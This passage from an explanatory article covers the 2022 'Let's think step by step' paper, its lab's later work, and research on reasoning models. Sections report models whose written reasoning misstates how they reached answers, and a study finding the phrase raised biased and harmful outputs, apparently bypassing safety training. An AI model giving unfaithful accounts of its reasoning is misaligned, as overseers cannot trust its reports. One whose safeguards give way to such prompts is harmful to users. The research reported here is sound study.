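On GSM8K, the method raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, while the phrase raised it to 75.1%. The method helped more than the phrase for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, which scored 9.9% with greedy decoding, 17.5% with the phrase and 25.1% with the method. Neither model had instruction training, so such training can't be the source of the steps. Useful solutions were already among the likely continuations, and the phrase makes the model more likely to produce them.

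The method helped much less on unfamiliar and longer tasks. On the coin-flip task, PaLM 2-L rose from 70% to 94% with two people but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that correct solutions became hard to find once a problem needed three or more such steps. They think worked examples do teach the model a procedure on these artificial tasks. They also link how easily correct steps can be found to how common the type of task is in the training text. Elicitation therefore explains school arithmetic well, since the model has probably learned from many written solutions, but that doesn't show that the model has a general reasoning ability.

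### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

Researchers now have a similar disagreement about reasoning models, which developers often train by rewarding final answers that a program can check. They disagree about whether this training adds reasoning ability or elicits what the base model (the model before this training) already had. According to Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the best-known evidence for elicitation comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that when both models get many attempts at each problem, the base model catches up with the trained one in the number of problems it solves at least once.

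The 2026 study looked for the few words that account for the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, which works much like a trigger phrase, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The team then let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90% of the gain.

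The trained model chose those tokens, and they may contain much of what it had learned, so we can't conclude that the base model already had 90% of the skill. When the team used the base model's own first choice at such points instead, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers evidence that training can give a model new abilities. It reports that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Other problems stopped being solvable, so the totals hid the gain. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues for new abilities, saying that training improves small skills until the model can combine them into solutions it did not produce before. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes which outputs a model favours but not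 how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training makes it succeed routinely, that could count as elicitation, since the solution was always possible, or as a new skill, since nobody could have relied on it before. The 2022 phrase is an easier case because it doesn't change the model's weights.

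### Whether the steps explain the answer

"Reasoning" can mean writing steps that improve an answer or that report how the model reached it. Accuracy figures can show only whether the steps improve answers. Researchers call the steps faithful if they match the process that produced the answer, and a model can score well even when its steps are unfaithful.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased the model towards a particular answer by adding features to the test questions. They found that the steps sometimes justified an answer the model had already settled on, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts. To check for this, Lanham and colleagues asked for the answer without any steps, inserted mistakes into the steps, reworded them, or replaced them with meaningless tokens. If inserting a mistake leaves the answer unchanged, for example, the model probably wasn't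 relying on that step.

By the simplest of these checks, the steps on MultiArith clearly mattered, because text-davinci-002 solved at least 366 more problems with them than without. The steps could still have been an inaccurate account of what led to a particular answer. This is more likely on questions that a model can answer without steps, where the written reasoning may make no difference.

Recent measurements of faithfulness in reasoning models vary widely. When researchers at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models hints, the written reasoning mentioned using them in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same review cites a 2026 study by Young in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models, and training method predicted it better than model size did. Another study it cites found that rewarding correct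 answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. But *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though on only one type of hint.

These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly, but they show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee an honest account of the model's reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) explains that training may not fix this because the reward depends on the answer and doesn't directly require the steps to produce or even support it.

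### Biased and harmful answers

If the phrase draws on patterns from training, it can bring out undesirable ones too. Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that their method shares the biases of the underlying models. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues tested this on three of OpenAI's instruction-trained models in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022). They used three sets of questions about stereotypes, in which the right choice was always some version of "unknown", and 200 questions that asked for harmful instructions.

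One question describes a Mormon man and a Hindu man talking about their families and asks which of them has more than one wife. Asked directly, a model chose "Not enough info". When the prompt included the phrase, the model reasoned that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man.

Across all three models, the phrase raised the rate of biased answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points and of harmful ones by 19.4. The averages hide large differences:

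| Model | Change in unbiased answers (points) | Responses discouraging harm, without → with the phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | −11 | 19 → 18 |
| text-davinci-002 | −18 | 19 → 15 |
| text-davinci-003 | +2 | 78 → 25 |

Nearly all of the increase in harmful answers came from text-davinci-003, the only one of the three models that usually discouraged harm when asked directly. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that writing out steps bypassed its safety training. On stereotypes, the same model did slightly better with the phrase. When the prompt explicitly told the models to treat people equally and choose "unknown" if information was missing, text-davinci-003 lost about one point on average, but text-davinci-002 still lost 12.

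Later studies don't show that reasoning generally makes bias worse. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that bias can build up during reasoning, but that switching reasoning off made the models perform worse. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning greatly reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference in Gemini and Llama models. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting did not reliably reduce gender bias, even in larger models and those trained to reason. Researchers have to measure the effect for each model and type of bias, and can't infer it from a gain in arithmetic.

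## The paper's influence and its place in Matsuo's laboratory

Researchers cited the paper more than 2,000 times in its first two years. This count, from 24 May 2024, appears in the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab interview with Kojima without the name of the citation index used. Many citations are passing mentions, so the total is a better measure of how well known the paper is than of how much later work depends on it.

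Zhou and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used the score of "Let's think step by step" as the baseline to beat in their automatic searches for better prompts, and Pushkin and colleagues were still measuring the phrase's effect in 2026. The phrase also seems to have influenced the titles of later papers. Besides Shaikh and colleagues' *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, there are "Let's Verify Step by Step", "Why think step by step?" and "How to think step-by-step", all from 2023 or 2024.

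The paper came out six months before ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 popularized prompt engineering (writing and refining prompts to get better results). Kojima told the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab interviewer that he was proud to have provided one of the sources for this research. His claim is fair and modest, since Reynolds and McDonell had written about "prompt programming" in 2021. The Tokyo paper reported a large, measured effect that anyone with access to a model could try to reproduce by typing one sentence.

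### Credit shared with Few-shot-CoT

The Tokyo paper built on Few-shot-CoT and showed how to get the reasoning steps without examples. In *テキスト生成の仕組み* ("How text generation works"), a set of University of Tokyo teaching slides for educators, Yoshida (2026) divides the credit this way, citing Wei and colleagues at Google for chain of thought and Kojima and colleagues for the phrase "Let's think step by step". Even a 2025 paper with Kojima, Iwasawa and Matsuo among its authors cites the Google paper when it introduces chain of thought.

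Credit for reasoning models is harder to divide. The models write out steps without seeing examples, which is closer to Zero-shot-CoT than to Few-shot-CoT, but that doesn't show that their developers drew on the Tokyo paper.

### From using models to building them

Language models were only one of the laboratory's interests. An introductory slide deck by the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab (2024) says the laboratory's basic research centres on world models, which learn to simulate their surroundings and predict what will happen next. The deck gives the 2022 paper one slide, under prompt engineering, and credits Kojima with discovering the phrase "Let's think step by step". Other slides cover robotics, teaching, work with companies and the 26 startups that had come out of the laboratory.

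In April 2023, just after Kojima finished his doctorate, the laboratory asked him to develop its own language model. That August it released Weblab-10B, a model with 10 billion parameters. Its training data combined Japanese and English text, partly because much less Japanese text is available. Kojima says that further training, mainly in English, also improved the model's performance in Japanese, so some of what it learned carried over between the languages. According to the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab deck, it was the best publicly available model in Japan at the time.

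Kojima had hoped that building a model would help him understand what happens inside one, but he told the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab interviewer that it didn't. He said that creating a model had turned out to be different from understanding one. He compared a language model to an organism from an unknown planet, which researchers first have to observe in detail.

The laboratory then helped others build larger models. In February 2024, Japan's economy ministry started GENIAC, a programme to develop the country's own AI models. Kojima led the technical support team for a GENIAC project to build a 50-billion-parameter model. His team published standard code for the whole development process, and several groups competing in the project built on it.

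Weblab-10B and GENIAC did not continue the 2022 paper's question about what models can already do, but the language transfer in Weblab-10B led Kojima to study how models handle several languages. Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Research* page lists the resulting paper, which Kojima, Matsuo, Iwasawa and two others presented at a 2024 conference. They studied English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, looking for language-specific neurons, which are units inside the model tied to one language. Kojima says these neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers, and that the experiments showed how they affect the model's output. Like the 2022 paper, the study concerned abilities a model already has, but the researchers looked for them inside the model instead of changing the prompt.

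Around December 2023, Kojima also started a group called Understanding and Controlling LLM, which had about 15 members by the following May, most of them students. The group studies why language models work so well, social risks such as bias and false statements, and how to remove something a model has learned. Because the 2022 method makes the text a model has to process longer, Kojima also wants to know whether a passage of 1,000 characters could be compressed into the equivalent of three without losing what the model needs.

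### Mapping the steps inside a model

The laboratory returned to step-by-step reasoning with Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*. Kojima, Iwasawa and Matsuo are the other three authors. The 2022 paper had judged reasoning mainly by whether the final answer was right. The new study examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, and turned them into a map of the solution called a reasoning graph. The researchers built these graphs as follows:

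1. The model solves a set of mathematical problems, and each line it writes counts as one step.
2. For each step, the researchers average the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer, usually about 90% of the way through the network. This gives one list of numbers per step.
3. A standard clustering method, K-means, sorts the steps from all the problems into 200 groups with similar numbers. Each group is a node, or point, on the graph.
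4. For each problem, arrows join the nodes in the order in which the model visited them. The length of an arrow is the distance between the centres of the two groups.

The groups often correspond to recognisable kinds of step. On GSM8K, one group contained multiplications, another contained additions, and a third contained lines beginning with "Wait", where the model stops to check itself. If a model multiplies, adds, writes "Wait" and then multiplies again, its path returns to the multiplication node and forms a cycle. Two multiplications in a row don't count as a cycle.

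Minegishi and colleagues measured three properties of each graph, including its cycles and its diameter. To calculate the diameter, they found the shortest route between every pair of connected nodes and took the longest of these routes. A large diameter means that the model passed through internal states that are far apart.

The third was the small-world index, which compares a graph with a random one:

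*S* = (*C* / *C*ᵣ) / (*L* / *L*ᵣ)

Here *C* is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are also linked to each other, and *L* is the average length of the shortest routes between nodes. *C*ᵣ and *L*ᵣ are the values expected for a random graph with the same number of nodes and links. The index is high when nodes form tight local groups but routes across the graph stay fairly short.

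The main comparison was between the base model Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model's graphs had about five cycles per problem, clearly more than the base model's. They also had larger diameters at every layer tested and a small-world index about six times as high. Cycles became more common as problems got harder, from GSM8K to the competition-level problems of MATH500 to the 2024 AIME.

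Among reasoning models of four sizes, the largest had the highest accuracy on AIME, the most cycles per problem and the largest diameter. But the second largest, with 14 billion parameters, was the only one to produce a cycle on every problem, and it was less accurate. Its solutions sometimes switched between languages and repeated themselves, so some cycles indicate flawed reasoning. Minegishi and colleagues link redundant cycles to overthinking, or reasoning for longer than necessary. The model tested in the 2022 paper had made a similar mistake on the Ferris wheel problem.

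The team also used the graphs to compare training data. They trained a Qwen model on two versions of a set of 1,000 worked solutions, and the newer version produced graphs with larger diameters. According to the data set's developers, it also produced higher accuracy, with 94.4% against 92.6% on MATH500 and 56.7% against 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difference of two problems out of 30.

The study gives a useful description of how the two kinds of model differ, but weaker evidence about why one is more accurate. Better reasoning and certain graph shapes go together, but the results don't show that the shapes cause the improvement. Reasoning models tend to write much longer solutions, and a longer path has more chances to return to one of the 200 nodes or reach a distant one. A return to the addition node may also be a new addition rather than a check of the first.

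### What two kinds of training change

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025), by Matsutani, Takashiro, Minegishi, Kojima, Iwasawa and Matsuo, addresses the dispute over what reinforcement learning (RL) adds to a base model. It compares RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. Its SFT models were DeepSeek's imitation-trained models, which the earlier study had used as its reasoning models.

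For each competition problem, the researchers had every model write 256 solutions. They grouped solutions with similar wording, then counted the groups of correct and incorrect ones:

- **RL** sharply reduced the number of different incorrect solutions, but it also reduced the number of different correct ones.
- **SFT** increased the number of different correct solutions and left many incorrect ones in place.
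- **SFT followed by RL** first added correct solutions and then removed incorrect ones, which may explain why developers get good results by training in that order.

The RL result helps explain why the base model in Yue and colleagues' study caught up when given many attempts. RL makes a correct answer more likely on any one attempt, but leaves the model with fewer ways to reach it. On this evidence, RL looks more like elicitation, and Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches strategies the base model lacked. However, they group solutions by comparing sequences of characters, so two solutions that use the same method in different words could count as different. They also relied mainly on existing models and didn't control for differences in training data.

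They then built reasoning graphs from sentences. A separate language program turned each sentence into a list of numbers, which let them put all four kinds of model on the same map of 2,000 nodes. When they ranked the nodes from most to least visited, visits fell roughly exponentially, in proportion to *e*^(−*λR*) for the node of rank *R*. RL made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, so the model relied more on a few kinds of step. SFT reduced the steepness to about a third, so the model's reasoning was spread over many kinds of step.

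The second study also qualifies the first one's emphasis on cycles. RL and SFT made small cycles more common by about the same amount, yet the SFT models were much more accurate than those trained with RL alone. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that local patterns can't fully explain performance and that the overall shape of the graph matters too. In the base models, the steps formed separate communities with few links between them. RL connected these communities through a few busy hubs, while SFT made the whole graph easier to cross.

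These studies and *Omanic* are the laboratory's closest continuation of the 2022 paper. They examine what the written steps do and where the ability to produce them comes from, questions that could not be answered by measuring accuracy alone.

### Matsuo's own statements

Matsuo co-authored all three of these later studies, but he rarely discusses step-by-step reasoning in his public slides. He doesn't mention the 2022 paper or its phrase in the text of seven of his slide decks, prepared for ministries, professional bodies and other audiences between February 2023 and April 2025. He may have mentioned it aloud, and the talks were mostly about jobs, industry and national strategy, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks of the paper. In the latest deck, he listed himself as chair of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, a post he had held since 2023.

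In February 2023, Matsuo (2023), in *AIの進化と日本の戦略* ("The evolution of AI and Japan's strategy"), described sensitivity to wording as a weakness of models before ChatGPT. The 2022 paper had used this sensitivity to get better answers. According to Matsuo, a slightly casual phrase could make the earlier models misunderstand a question and give an irrelevant answer. He credited ChatGPT's improvement to training on conversations.

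The same deck comes closest to the paper's argument about elicitation. Matsuo wrote that a model trained only to predict the next word learns to work with mathematical concepts if the text is mathematical. He added that once many people began using the models, researchers were surprised by how much the models had learned. He also wrote that asking ChatGPT to play a role brought out striking abilities, but he didn't mention asking it to write out steps.

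Later in 2023, Matsuo presented prompt writing as a new kind of work. He told the economy ministry in *生成AI時代の人材育成* ("Developing talent in the age of generative AI") that the AI company Anthropic was offering prompt engineers $250,000 to $330,000 a year. He told the labour ministry in *生成AIの技術動向と影響* ("Technical trends and effects of generative AI") that the choice of prompt was very important and that the job required knowledge of language models.

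By the end of the year, Matsuo was arguing in *生成AIの進展と活用可能性* ("Progress and possible uses of generative AI") that prompt engineering would probably not disappear as long as people communicate in language. He compared prompts to the manuals and instructions that organisations give their staff, and observed that a model behaves more reliably when the prompt reads somewhat like a computer program. His prediction was about giving instructions in general, which users still have to do even though trigger phrases now matter less.

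Matsuo's 2024 and 2025 slides contain less about prompting. In *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* ("Trends in generative AI and Japan's prospects"), from May 2024, he included Weblab-10B and GENIAC in a survey of Japan's AI work. The following March, in *技術者の役割・未来* ("The role and future of engineers"), Matsuo (2025) praised DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning and showed it solving a problem from the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. He also argued that AI was creating a new kind of science, in which models with vast numbers of parameters make good predictions that people can't necessarily understand.

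*AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* ("Latest AI trends and the growth of the ecosystem"; Matsuo, 2025), from April 2025, reports a fuller test by the newspaper Nikkei and two partners. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 took that year's entrance examination for the university's most competitive course, and teachers from a large exam-preparation school marked their answers. The pass mark was 368.7 out of 550; o1 scored 374 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 369. Matsuo used the result to show how fast AI was advancing. Neither of his 2025 decks explains how reasoning models work or connects them to his laboratory's research on chains of thought.
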